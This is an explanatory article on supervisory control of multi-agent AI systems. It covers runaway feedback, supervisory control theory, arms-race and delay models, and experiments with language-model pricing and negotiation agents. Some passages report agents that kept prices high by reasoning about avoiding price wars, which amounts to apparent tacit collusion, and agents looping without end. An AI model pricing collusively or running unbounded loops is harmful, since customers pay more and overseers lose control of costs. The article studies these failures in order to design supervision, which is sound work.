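# Supervisory control of multi-agent AI systems: detecting and damping runaway feedback among negotiating agents

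## What is a runaway loop between agents, and what does a supervisor do about it?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and starts again. Firms let such agents make purchases and set prices, so the result one agent observes is often another agent's latest move. Two agents responding to each other in this way can drive up a price even when both have the goal of keeping it low.

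Suppose two firms each send a purchasing agent to bid for the same month of warehouse space, and each agent is instructed to stay 10 percent above its rival's latest bid. The first opens at 100 euros, the second bids 110, the first bids 121, and after ten such raises the bid is 259. The price keeps rising because each bid prompts the other agent to bid higher. This happens even though neither agent has malfunctioned and each instruction makes sense on its own, since a firm that badly needs the space does have to outbid the other.

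Engineers call this *positive feedback*, a loop in which a change comes back as a further change in the same direction. If the first agent had opened one euro higher, its next bid would have been 1.21 euros higher. The factor by which a change is multiplied in one trip round the loop, here 1.21, is the *loop gain*. With *negative feedback*, the change comes back in the opposite direction. If both agents had a fixed budget and asked for fewer square metres whenever the price rose, the lower demand would pull the price back down. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines both together as output that returns as input and either amplifies or dampens what the system does. It gives the 2010 flash crash in US share trading as one of the best-known cases among automated agents.

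The price level in this example is part of the *aggregate state*, the quantities that describe the whole group rather than any one agent, such as total orders or message rate. A *supervisor* is a program, AI agent or institution that watches a group of agents and can forbid, delay or limit their actions. A *subordinate agent* is one that pursues its own goal under these restrictions.

A shared budget shows why a supervisor needs a view of the whole group. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a team of agents with a fixed daily pool of credits for an outside service. Each agent calls the service whenever a call helps its own task, none has a reason to hold back, and the pool runs out well before the reset. Someone who audited the agents one at a time would find only reasonable calls,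 because the problem is visible only in the total.

### Escalation, oscillation and the negotiation that never ends

The warehouse bids show *escalation*, in which a quantity moves in one direction by growing steps until a budget or some outside rule stops it.

*Oscillation* can occur without positive feedback. Two agents might share a service that can handle 100 requests a minute, with each agent seeing only the previous minute's total. Each sends 70 requests if that total was under 100 and 30 if it was over. The service then receives 140 requests one minute and 60 the next, for as long as the agents run. Each correction is in the right direction, but it is too large and is based on a total that is a minute old (the *loop delay*). A repeating swing that neither dies out nor grows without bound is a *limit cycle*. This one averages exactly 100 requests a minute, so a supervisor that looked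 only at hourly totals would miss it.

In the third failure, the agents keep answering each other without ever committing to a deal. No quantity has to change, and the price may have settled long ago. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that after a person deliberately started a loop between two language-model agents, they kept replying to each other for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the fragments of text that such models process).

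A runaway loop can have a mundane cause. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scanner that searches program code for paths where a model's output leads back to another call of the model, with no limit on turns, time or spending. It flagged 74 potential cases in 6,549 projects. In one confirmed case, the program kept asking a model for a plan until the answer had the right format, so it would have continued for as long as the model got the format wrong. The count includes loops like this one, which occur inside a single agent, so it is poor evidence of how often two negotiating agents fail to finish.

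The three are worth distinguishing because a fix for one can leave the others unaffected. A ceiling of 120 euros stops the warehouse escalation at the second answer, but it doesn't stop two agents from exchanging courtesies at 110 euros for a week. A limit of twenty messages ends that exchange, but escalating bidders who start at 100 euros have reached 612 by their twentieth message. Neither rule fixes the oscillating service, which needs smaller or better-timed corrections.

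### Fast decisions below, slow limits above

*Hierarchical control* divides the work by speed. Agents or simple controllers in the bottom layer respond immediately to local conditions. The layer above acts less often, using a summary of information from below. It adjusts the lower layer's limits and targets but leaves the individual moves to that layer.

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), a language model proposes targets every five minutes for the composition of a distillation column's two products, and a regulatory layer below works towards them. Before a target reaches that layer, a fixed set of rules checks it against physical bounds. If the rules reject it, the model may revise it at most twice per cycle. After that, the program resends the last accepted target, or aborts the run if there is none. The program also limits how fast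 an accepted target can move. The column has no agents working against each other, so the example illustrates this division of labour but doesn't test it on negotiating agents. It does include a safeguard that is easy to forget, a limit on the supervisor's own loop of proposal and rejection.

The less often a supervisor checks on the agents, the more it depends on limits that work between checks. If the warehouse agents bid once a second and their supervisor checks once a minute, they can make sixty bids between checks, and at 10 percent each those bids multiply the price by about 300. A supervisor that only reacts will always act too late here, so it has to set a price ceiling or a minimum wait between bids in advance.

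Designers have to decide how much information agents send up to the supervisor. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, notes that leaders who receive too little lose touch with conditions below, and that too much can overwhelm them. Moore also suggests that clear lines of authority reduce the oscillations that may occur in teams of equals, but bases this on a design argument rather than measurements.

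A supervisor in this sense is different from an *orchestrator*, a program that splits a job into tasks and hands them out. Moore's classic example of an orchestrator is the Contract Net Protocol, in which a manager announces a task, collects bids from other agents and gives the task to the best bidder. Allocating tasks does not stop two winning contractors from then outbidding each other for the same lorry.

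People now use the term "supervisor" for both orchestration and supervision. *Mozi* (2026), a system of language-model agents for drug discovery, has a "Supervisor Agent" that plans the work, delegates steps to workers and replans when a step fails. That is mostly orchestration. But Mozi also restricts in code which tools each worker can reach, which is supervision. A supervisor in the strict sense must be able to stop a move that an agent is about to make.

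### What a supervisor can forbid, and what it cannot

The older, narrower meaning of "supervisor" comes from control theory. *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains that the theory adopted the word for a "disabling agent", to distinguish it from a controller, which is conventionally a "forcing agent". This distinction matters a good deal for negotiations.

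Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, describe a system purely by the order in which events happen: a machine accepts a part, a machine breaks down, a network loses a packet. A supervisor can prevent *controllable* events but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as the breakdown or the lost packet. After each event, the supervisor uses the history so far to list the events that may come next, always including every uncontrollable event. One of the listed events then occurs, but in the basic theory the supervisor cannot force a particular one.

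From this follows an exact test of which rules a supervisor can enforce. Let $L$ be the set of all event histories that are physically possible, $\Sigma_u$ the set of uncontrollable events, and $\overline{K}$ the set of histories that the rule allows, including unfinished ones. The rule is enforceable when

$$\overline{K}\,\Sigma_u \cap L \subseteq \overline{K}.$$

If an uncontrollable event can follow an allowed history, the resulting history must also be allowed. Ramadge and Wonham show that a rule that fails this test has a unique largest part that passes, though that part may be empty. A supervisor that enforces this part is the least restrictive one possible. They also want the supervised system to be *nonblocking*, meaning that from every point it reaches, some sequence of events still leads to a completed task.

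Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The supervisor can close any door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to get back to where they started. There are 25 combinations of positions, but the computed supervisor needs only two states of its own. When one animal leaves its home room, the supervisor shuts the other in.

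Suppose a negotiation has three states: a buyer's *offer* is on the table, a seller's *counter-offer* is on the table, or the two have reached a *commitment*. If a subordinate agent's message takes effect only after passing through the supervisor, what the supervisor can disable depends on whose agents are its subordinates.

| Event | Change of state | Supervisor over both agents | Supervisor over the buyer only |
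|---|---|---|---|
| Seller makes a counter-offer | offer → counter-offer | can disable | cannot |
| Buyer makes a new offer | counter-offer → offer | can disable | can disable |
| Seller accepts | offer → commitment | can disable | cannot |
| Buyer accepts | counter-offer → commitment | can disable | can disable |
| Market price moves | none | cannot | cannot |

Suppose the buyer's firm wants no commitment above 120 euros. A supervisor over both agents can let them haggle at any price and disable only the acceptances above 120. A supervisor over the buyer alone cannot disable the seller's acceptances, so it must also disable the buyer's offers above 120. Otherwise, the buyer could offer 125 and the seller could accept. The seller can still make a counter-offer of 130, because it becomes binding only if the buyer accepts, and the supervisor can disable that acceptance.

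The same small model shows that a nonblocking system can still run forever. The agents can alternate offers and counter-offers without end, and the system still counts as nonblocking because commitment is always one event away. To end the negotiation, the supervisor has to count offers and disable new ones after, say, the fifth. But combining this rule with the price rule creates a new problem. If the seller answers the fifth offer with 130, the price rule disables the buyer's acceptance and the counting rule disables a new offer, so the negotiation is stuck. Either rule alone would have left a way to finish. Ramadge and Wonham treat the general case, in which two nonblocking supervisors together block the system, and Wonham and colleagues warn of the same conflict among local supervisors that don't account for their joint effect. If the designer computes a single supervisor over both agents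 from the two rules together, it disables any counter-offer above 120 after the fifth offer, though it still cannot make anyone accept.

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) applies supervisory control theory to the tool calls of language-model agents, and treats tool results and human decisions as uncontrollable. In the classical theory, as applied to factories, a disabled event does not occur. A language-model agent, however, receives the refusal as an error and may propose again, and each attempt requires another call to the model. A supervisor that only refuses can therefore create a new loop between itself and the agent.

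The number of joint states is another difficulty. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states. Twenty of these three-state negotiations have almost 3.5 billion. An exact model of every position is therefore rarely practical for a large group of agents, which is one reason to supervise through the aggregate state.

The basic theory also tracks only the order of events, not time, but most practical limits are about time. *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2013) uses a version in which each tick of a clock is itself an event. In this version, the supervisor can hold some events back indefinitely, but it needs an event it can force to ensure that something happens before the next tick. For example, a supervisor without forcible events can make an agent wait ten minutes, but it can't guarantee an answer within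 ten minutes. *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing* (Reniers and Cai, 2024) adds forcible events to the untimed theory as well, and allows them to pre-empt uncontrollable ones. A supervisor with that power could close a negotiation before an unwanted acceptance arrived.

A supervisor can use these powers to make four kinds of intervention. A *rate limit* caps how many actions an agent may take, or how large a change it may make, in a given time. A pause, or *circuit breaker*, halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. A *consensus rule* lets a group act only when a set number of members agree, or moves the members towards a common value. A *random delay*, also called jitter, makes each agent wait a random time so that many agents do not act at once.

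## Under what conditions do agents' responses grow instead of settling?

When two agents respond to each other in turn, each by a fixed proportion, their moves grow if the product of the two proportions, called the loop gain, is above 1. Two booksellers on Amazon provided an unusually clear example in 2011. Their pricing programs followed fixed rules, with no language model and apparently no learning, so an outsider could work out the proportions.

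Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a colleague in his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at 35.54 dollars, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost 1,730,045.91. Eisen kept watching the page and worked out both rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One trip round the loop therefore multiplied each price by

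$$0.9983 \times 1.270589 \approx 1.268.$$

At 26.8 percent a day, a price doubles in a little under three days. The more expensive copy rose in ten rounds from about 2.2 million dollars, on the day of the discovery, to its peak of almost 23.7 million on 18 April. Under the same two rules, a price starting at 100 dollars would have taken 52 days to reach that peak.

Each rule has a plausible motive. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its good ratings to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to buy the book elsewhere. The price would have climbed with any markup above about 0.17 percent, because that was enough to outweigh the other seller's discount. A markup of 0.2 percent gives a gain of 1.0003 per round, so at one round a day the price would take more than six years to double. At one round a second,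 it would double in 39 minutes. A supervisor therefore needs to know the time per round as well as the gain.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to 106.23 dollars, and bordeebook's followed to 134.97. The price then began climbing again, and Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, reported a price of 237.19 dollars on 23 April. One of the sellers may have changed something, because this figure doesn't fit a whole number of rounds at the old multiples. A reset only changes the starting price, so to stop the climb somebody has to change a multiple or add a ceiling.

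If bordeebook had instead charged 60 dollars plus half of profnath's price, the gain would have been 0.9983 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The fixed 60 dollars affects where the price settles but not the gain. Each round would have roughly halved the gap between bordeebook's price and the 119.80 dollars at which it settles. Even starting from 23.7 million dollars, the price would have come within a dollar of that level after 25 rounds.

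### Damping in an arms race

Most agents also have costs that hold them back, and these grow with their own position. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, put reaction and restraint into one pair of equations. He began this work, as Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, recounts, while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. The equations describe two rival nations:

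$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ky - ax + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h.$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the two nations' levels of arms. The coefficients $k$ and $l$ measure how strongly each nation reacts to the other's arms, and the damping coefficients $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly the expense and fatigue of its own arms restrain it. The constants $g$ and $h$ represent grievances that don't depend on the level of arms. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, shows that the equilibrium is stable if $ab > kl$ and unstable if $ab < kl$.

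For two identical nations, adding the equations shows that a disturbance to the total, $x + y$, grows at the rate $k - a$. Subtracting them shows that the gap, $x - y$, shrinks at the rate $k + a$. With $k = l = 1$ and $a = b = 0.8$, a disturbance to the total grows at a rate of 0.2 and doubles about every 3.5 units of time. Raising $a$ and $b$ to 1.1 makes it shrink at a rate of 0.1 and halve about every 7 units. The gap closes in both cases, so a supervisor watching only the gap would think that the rivals were calming down even as they escalated in the first case.

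An arms race doesn't need hostility on either side. If both nations in the earlier unstable case are content and want nothing from each other, with $g = h = -1$, their arms balance at a level of 5. They disarm if both start at 4, but race upwards if both start at 6. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent is only defensiveness.

Richardson also considered nations that react to the gap between them rather than to the rival's level. Their responses always settle, because a nation that wants only to catch up has less reason to arm as its own level rises. He thought this model inadequate for nations, since arms races do occur, but it is still useful for writing agents' instructions. "Match your rival" gives a gain of exactly 1, the borderline between settling and growing, and any cost the agent itself bears moves it towards settling. "Stay 10 percent above your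 rival", the instruction that the warehouse bidders followed, gives a gain of 1.21.

Dividing $ab > kl$ by $ab$ gives

$$\frac{k}{a} \times \frac{l}{b} < 1.$$

The ratio $k/a$ is the amount by which one nation's arms eventually rise if the other permanently adds one unit. So Richardson's condition is again a condition on the loop gain, which is 1.56 in the unstable case above and 0.83 in the stable one. It is an instance of what control engineers call the *small-gain condition*: a loop settles if each part settles when left alone and the product of the largest factors by which the parts can amplify a disturbance is below 1.

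A supervisor can apply this test without a full model of any agent, because it requires only an upper limit on how strongly each one responds. The test is conservative, so a system can fail it and still settle. In Richardson's equations, for example, if one nation cut its arms whenever the other armed, arms levels would settle however strongly the nations reacted. A gain above 1 makes responses grow only if the change comes back in the same direction or too late.

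Smith points out that three nations can be unstable together even though every pair among them is stable. With $k = 1$ and $a = 1.1$ for every nation, two nations settle at a rate of 0.1. With three, each nation reacts to two others, so the total grows at a rate of 2 − 1.1 = 0.9. Testing each pair separately would not reveal this instability.

Richardson compared the equations with the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from 199 million pounds in 1909 to 289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increases against the total, they lay close to a straight line whose slope put $k - a$ at about 0.73 a year, but the line had only four points. Smith objects that processes inside each country could produce the same exponential growth without any reaction to a rival, and concludes that later studies found only limited evidence for stable equations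 of this type. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but then the relation apparently broke down. The equations are useful for working out when mutual reaction runs away, but they are poor at forecasting any particular rivalry.

### Old information and overshoot

How strongly agents can safely correct a deviation depends on how old their information is. Suppose some agents share a queue of work that they want to keep at a target length. Let $x(t)$ be the excess over the target at step $t$. At each step the agents remove a fraction $q$ of the excess as it stood $d$ steps earlier, where $d$ is the loop delay:

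$$x(t+1) = x(t) - q\,x(t-d).$$

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, gives the exact condition under which the excess dies out:

$$0 < q < 2\cos\frac{d\pi}{2d+1}.$$

Matsunaga credits the result to a 1994 paper by Kuruklis and to Levin and May's *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976), which appeared in a population biology journal. The result is purely mathematical, so it applies to both fish stocks and software, provided the equation describes them.

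The upper limit on $q$ is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten. For long delays the limit is close to $\pi/(2d+1)$, so doubling the delay roughly halves the strongest safe correction. The table shows a queue that has been 10 units over its target for some time, with agents that remove 80 percent of the excess they see.

| Step | No delay | Delay of one step | Delay of two steps |
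|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −7.6 | −14 |
| 4 | 0 | −2.8 | −15.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.3 | −10.8 |
| 6 | 0 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| 8 | 0 | −1.5 | 21.5 |

With a delay of two steps, the agents keep removing work after the excess is gone, then notice the shortage just as late. After eight steps, the queue is further from its target than when they began. Kephart, Hogg and Huberman found related oscillations in a model of agents that choose between resources using delayed information.

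The fraction $q$ is the combined fraction of the excess that the whole group removes. If each agent removes 20 percent of the excess it sees, the queue still settles when one agent acts alone on information seven steps old. Four such agents together remove 80 percent, and the queue settles with a delay of one step but not two. Ten remove 200 percent, and the queue never settles even if their information is current, although each of these identical agents would pass a test on its own.

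The fractions add up like this only if the agents react to the same signal at the same time. That may be realistic. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that such synchronised reactions could become much stronger if a few frontier models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

Delay can upset Richardson's nations too. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, analyse a version in which each nation responds to both its own and its rival's arms as they were a time $\tau$ ago. Even when $ab > kl$, the nations settle only if the delay is below a threshold. For two identical nations their formula simplifies to

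$$\tau < \frac{\pi}{2(a+k)}.$$

With $k = 1$ and $a = 1.1$, the values that settled in the earlier example, the threshold is a delay of about 0.75 units of time. If the unit is a year, a delay of about nine months for intelligence work, debate and factory building is enough to upset the balance. Faria and Martynyuk corrected an earlier analysis by Hill, who had put the threshold three times too high.

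More damping always helps when there is no delay, but with delay it can lower the threshold, because $a$ appears in the formula's denominator. Raising $a$ from 1.1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.52. The nations respond so strongly to their own past levels that they overshoot sooner. An operator who tries to stop an oscillation by telling every agent to correct harder could make it worse.

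The effect of a delay also depends on which information is late. If each nation knew its own arms immediately and only its rival's arms after a delay, $ab > kl$ would guarantee settling however long the delay. This follows from the small-gain condition, since a delay postpones a response without enlarging it. Two bidders who learn of each other's bids late are therefore no more likely to run away than two who learn of them immediately, and any runaway is slower. Delay is dangerous when agents learn late about a quantity that they themselves are changing, such as a shared queue or budget.

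### Cycles, chaos and abrupt transitions

Every agent described so far follows a fixed rule. When agents learn, they change their rules in response to each other, and the group can then behave in ways that no single learner does.

*Multi-Agent Risks* takes Q-learning as one of its simplest examples. A Q-learning agent estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and adjusts the estimate after every result. Under modest conditions, a single agent that learns this way will arrive at the best possible policy, but several agents with partly conflicting interests can cycle through policies forever because each agent's learning keeps changing the others' environment.

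A cycle can defeat a system's purpose even if the cycle itself is harmless. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than their true value. *Multi-Agent Risks* cites an analysis by Paes Leme and colleagues in which automatic bidders in such auctions may never converge on their true values. The auction then fails to produce the truthful bids it was chosen for.

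*Chaos* is behaviour that follows a fixed rule exactly but depends so sensitively on the starting point that nobody can predict it far ahead. A textbook equation shows how little it takes:

$$x(t+1) = r\,x(t)\,(1 - x(t)).$$

With $r = 2.8$, the values settle at 0.64. With $r = 3.2$, they alternate between 0.51 and 0.80. With $r = 4$, two typical sequences that start a millionth apart are unrelated after about twenty steps. The change from settling to alternating is abrupt, since the values still settle slowly at $r = 2.99$ but don't settle at $r = 3.01$. At exactly $r = 3$, each step reverses a small deviation without shrinking it, so the gain has magnitude 1.

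Researchers have found chaos in many models of several agents learning at once, and in some of these models chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents rises. Most of this work concerns small abstract games and simple learning algorithms. As of February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks* reported no known cases of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The closest example it cites is a demonstration by Fort (2023), who connected a model that describes images and one that draws them in a loop. The loop's output stayed stable for some initial inputs but not for others.

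A small outside change, such as the arrival of a few more agents, can cause an abrupt transition, which *Multi-Agent Risks* calls a *phase transition*. Changing a setting inside the agents can also cause one. In one study of learning agents, changing how often they tried new actions altered the number of equilibria in the game and which of them were stable.

Tests of single agents miss this growth because they contain no feedback loop. Loop gain is a product of at least two factors, and a test of one agent measures only one of them. If a tester had held profnath's price fixed, bordeebook's program would have raised its own price once and stopped. If the tester had held bordeebook's price fixed instead, profnath's program would have made one small cut and stopped.

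*Multi-Agent Risks* notes that to test agents together, developers would have to coordinate with competitors whose agents theirs will meet, and that commercial secrecy makes this difficult. Governments could broker such tests, for example through AI safety institutes. Documentation can also fall out of date, because the usual "model card" describes a single frozen system, while agents may keep learning after deployment. Even a joint test covers only the partners and numbers of agents that the testers thought to include.

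### What the linear models leave out

Richardson's equations and the delay equation are *linear*, meaning that doubling a disturbance doubles every response to it. Real agents respond this way only to small changes, if at all.

In a linear model, a runaway loop grows forever, but real agents run out of money or capacity. The loop that priced a book at 23.7 million dollars could run so far because asking that price cost the sellers nothing until somebody bought the book. Limits on money or capacity don't necessarily make a loop settle. If the agents can add or remove at most five units per step in the queue with a two-step delay, its swings stop growing but never die out. The queue enters a limit cycle, swinging from 9 above its target to 9 below and back every ten steps.

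With non-linear terms in their model, Faria and Martynyuk find two possible outcomes when the delay reaches the threshold. In the "soft" case, the nations fall into a stable cycle around the old balance. In the "catastrophic" case, there is no stable cycle for them to settle into, and a large enough shock can push them out of balance even before the delay reaches the threshold. The linear condition is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to tell which one applies.

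Thresholds cause a different problem. The two agents from earlier, which each sent 70 requests after a quiet minute and 30 after a busy one, ignore almost every change in the total, but at 100 a difference of one request makes each of them change its output by 40. Their gain is zero at almost every total and very large at 100. An agent with a deadband, a minimum size below which it ignores a proposed change, behaves similarly. A tester who tries only small changes on such agents may see no response and wrongly conclude that larger changes would be safe too.

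Finally, agents change strategy. Richardson called his equations a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think", and profnath's owner evidently did stop to think once the price had reached 23.7 million dollars. A language-model agent might notice an absurd price at the third raise or never, and its response to the same bid could depend on what else it has just read. Its coefficient $k$ would then vary, so a supervisor that measured a safe gain last week would have to measure it again.

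## What runaway loops have been observed among AI agents?

Researchers look for runaway loops among language-model agents by putting several of them into a simulated market and recording what happens. They can't work out a fixed pricing multiple from a few days of prices, as Eisen did with the two booksellers, because a language-model agent doesn't have one. A collapse in the simulated market doesn't prove that there was a runaway loop, because agents can also fail without amplifying each other's behavior.

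### Sellers that undercut each other

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated five firms selling the same good for 365 days. Each firm starts with 500 dollars and is run by a language-model agent, which sets a price each day and decides how much stock to buy at 1 dollar a unit. The agent sees its firm's stock, cash and recent results, and a sample of rivals' prices from the day before. About 30 customers arrive each day, compare prices at a few randomly chosen firms, and buy from the cheapest. Each firm pays 2 dollars a day in overheads and a daily tax of 5 percent on its cash, and leaves the market permanently if its cash falls below zero.

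When customers compared three prices, the outcome depended on the model. Over three runs with five firms each, 13 of the 15 firms (87 percent) went bankrupt with Gemini 3 Flash, 10 (67 percent) with GPT 5.4, and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Gemini firms undercut each other until they were selling below their unit cost of 1 dollar. After most had failed, the survivor raised its price to about 3.42 dollars. The Sonnet firms settled at about 1.94 dollars without any help.

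Karten and colleagues then replaced some of the firms with "stabilizing firms", whose instructions are to stay above cost and not follow a rival's price down. How well this worked depended on how many prices each customer compared:

- With one price per customer, three stabilizing firms out of five brought bankruptcies down to between 13 and 20 percent for all three models.
- With three prices, three stabilizing firms still left more than 80 percent bankrupt for Gemini and GPT. Gemini needed all five, which reduced the figure to 7 percent.
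- With five prices, more than 65 percent went bankrupt for every model even when all five firms were stabilizing.

For GPT, the second result is worse than the 67 percent with no stabilizing firms, but with only three runs per setting, the difference may be due to chance.

Undercutting is a plausible positive-feedback loop. A firm that lowers its price takes customers from the others, which see the lower price the next day and lower theirs. But Karten and colleagues mainly report bankruptcies and average prices, and don't measure how much one firm cuts its price in response to another's cut. Firms in this market can also go bankrupt without any spiral. Under its rules, a firm that sells nothing and buys nothing loses 2 dollars plus 5 percent of its cash each day, so its 500 dollars last about 51 days. If every customer compares all five prices and one firm is always a cent cheaper, the other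 four will fail even if no firm changes its price after the first day. That could explain why so many firms failed when all five were instructed to price above cost. A cleaner test would fix four firms' prices and check whether the fifth kept cutting its own.

Karten and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, by letting it run firms in many simulated markets and reinforcing the decisions that led to good results. The share of firms that survived rose from 21 to 87 percent, and the price settled near 2 dollars. Survival among untrained competitors also rose, from zero to 68 percent, once they shared the market with trained firms. This fits a feedback loop, because a firm that doesn't respond to a price cut with its own gives the others less reason to cut again.

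These training markets lasted only 32 days, however, and the competitors were copies of a model that could not adapt. If the firms had the same starting cash and costs as in the long runs, a firm that sold nothing would still have had about $65 on day 32 and counted as a survivor. The result after training is therefore weak evidence about a whole year. The result before training is more informative, because a firm could fail within 32 days only by selling below cost or buying too much stock.

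### Sellers that keep prices high

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for some agents using the same Gemini model. In the paper's main market, two firms sell identical goods that cost 0.10 a unit to supply, and customers pay at most 0.36. The firm with the lower price sells all 1,000 units in each round, and if the prices are equal, the firms split the sales. Economic theory predicts that the firms will undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When conventional learning algorithms set the prices, 25 of 28 pairings ended near cost, though some took millions of rounds.

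One version of the language-model agent set a new price every round after reading a record of up to 100 earlier rounds, including its rival's prices. When two of these agents competed in five runs of 300 rounds, prices stayed high and customers kept 15 percent of the gains from trade. Another version revised its pricing every 25 or 50 rounds after seeing a summary of its own results at each price, but not its rival's prices. In ten runs of 2,000 rounds for each interval, prices fell quickly to near cost and customers kept 95 percent of those gains.

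Bichler and colleagues tested which difference mattered by changing one feature at a time in a second market, where the two firms' goods differ. They ran each variant five times. It made little difference whether the agent named a single price or gave probabilities for several. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup above the competitive level, as did replacing the round-by-round record with a summary. Doing both lowered the markup further.

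The agents' written notes suggest why. In the version that saw rival prices, 94 percent of the notes mentioned concerns such as avoiding a price war or restoring a high price, compared with 34 percent in the version that revised every 25 rounds. An agent has a reason not to cut its price if it expects a rival to respond with another cut. Bichler and colleagues warn that such notes may not reflect how the model arrived at its price.

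A steady high price is bad for customers, but it isn't a runaway loop. One of their runs does contain an upward loop. They paired the agent with a simple program that raises its price by 0.013 after a round with a sale and lowers it by the same amount after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Each tie gave the program a sale, so it raised its price again and the agent followed. Both reached the 0.36 ceiling in round 21 and stayed there. Unlike the booksellers' price increases, these didn't grow, but without the ceiling, nothing in the program's rule would have ended the climb.

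With three of the agents that saw rival prices, the price oscillated instead. It fell towards cost, one agent restored a high price, and the others undercut it again. For most of the run, the price moved between about 0.11 and 0.35. This looks like a limit cycle, but the evidence is a single run of 300 rounds, and the cycle may not have lasted. In a similar run with four agents, early attempts to raise the price also failed, but from round 74 all four kept their prices at the ceiling.

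### Why the prices went in opposite directions

Both studies used Gemini 3 Flash, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The two markets differ in several other ways.

| | Market of Karten and colleagues | Identical-goods market of Bichler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers | five | two in most runs |
| Lowest possible price | anything above zero | cost |
| Round without a sale | uses up cash | costs nothing |
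| Rival prices shown | a sample from the previous day | up to 100 rounds, or none |
| Decisions | price and stock | price only |

The price floor is the most important difference between the two studies. Bichler and colleagues did not allow prices below cost, so their agents could not have driven each other into losses. A firm in their study could also hold a high price while its rival took every sale, earn nothing in that round, and try again in the next. In *Agent Bazaar*, waiting uses up cash, and a firm has already paid for its unsold stock, so it may be willing to sell at almost any price.

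The information shown to the agents probably also contributes. An agent with a long record of one rival's prices can see that its own price cut last week led the rival to cut too, which is much harder to see from one day's prices at a random sample of firms. The length of the record alone probably doesn't decide the outcome, because prices also stayed high when Bichler and colleagues shortened it.

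The effect of instructions is less consistent. The agents that revised their pricing every 50 rounds had the same profit-oriented instructions as the high-price agents, yet they priced near cost. In *Agent Bazaar*, though, telling all five Gemini firms to stay above cost cut the bankruptcy rate from 87 to 7 percent when customers compared three prices. An instruction to seek profit still lets an agent match a rival's cut below cost, which the instruction to stay above cost forbids.

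Neither study changed these features one at a time between the two markets, so their relative importance is unknown. A supervisor should still be careful about hiding rivals' prices to prevent collusion, because seeing those prices may let agents see a price war coming and avoid it.

### Negotiations that settle slowly

Bargaining agents can negotiate for longer than they need to without entering a runaway loop. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller that makes a product for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer that resells it for 60, and only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds.

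In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its strategy, the agents would agree in the first or second round, after 1.25 rounds on average. In practice they took 2.98 rounds. They reached agreement in 98.9 percent of negotiations, and the rest ran into the ten-round limit. Each offer prompts a counter-offer, so there is feedback, but if the agents had been escalating, far more negotiations would have reached the limit. The experiment can't show how long the remaining 1 percent would have continued without the limit.

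The agents were told that a deal loses value with each round, by 10 percent a round in the mildest case. Counted this way, delay reduced the value the two sides could have created by 21 to 34 percent. A round between agents takes only seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

The oldest models settled fastest, in 2.75 rounds on average, but in 19.2 percent of their negotiations one side accepted a contract that lost it money. The most capable models averaged 3.25 rounds, and neither side ever accepted a losing contract. A supervisor that treated a third or fourth round as a warning sign would mostly interrupt negotiations that were about to end well.

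### The beer game

The *beer game* is a classroom exercise from the 1960s about a supply chain. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much beer to order from the next stage up, and a factory decides how much to brew. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill. Human players tend to turn a small change in demand into large swings at the factory, a pattern known as the *bullwhip effect*.

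In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to language-model agents and ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model.

| Agents | Average cost | Cost of worst run | Standard deviation, as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
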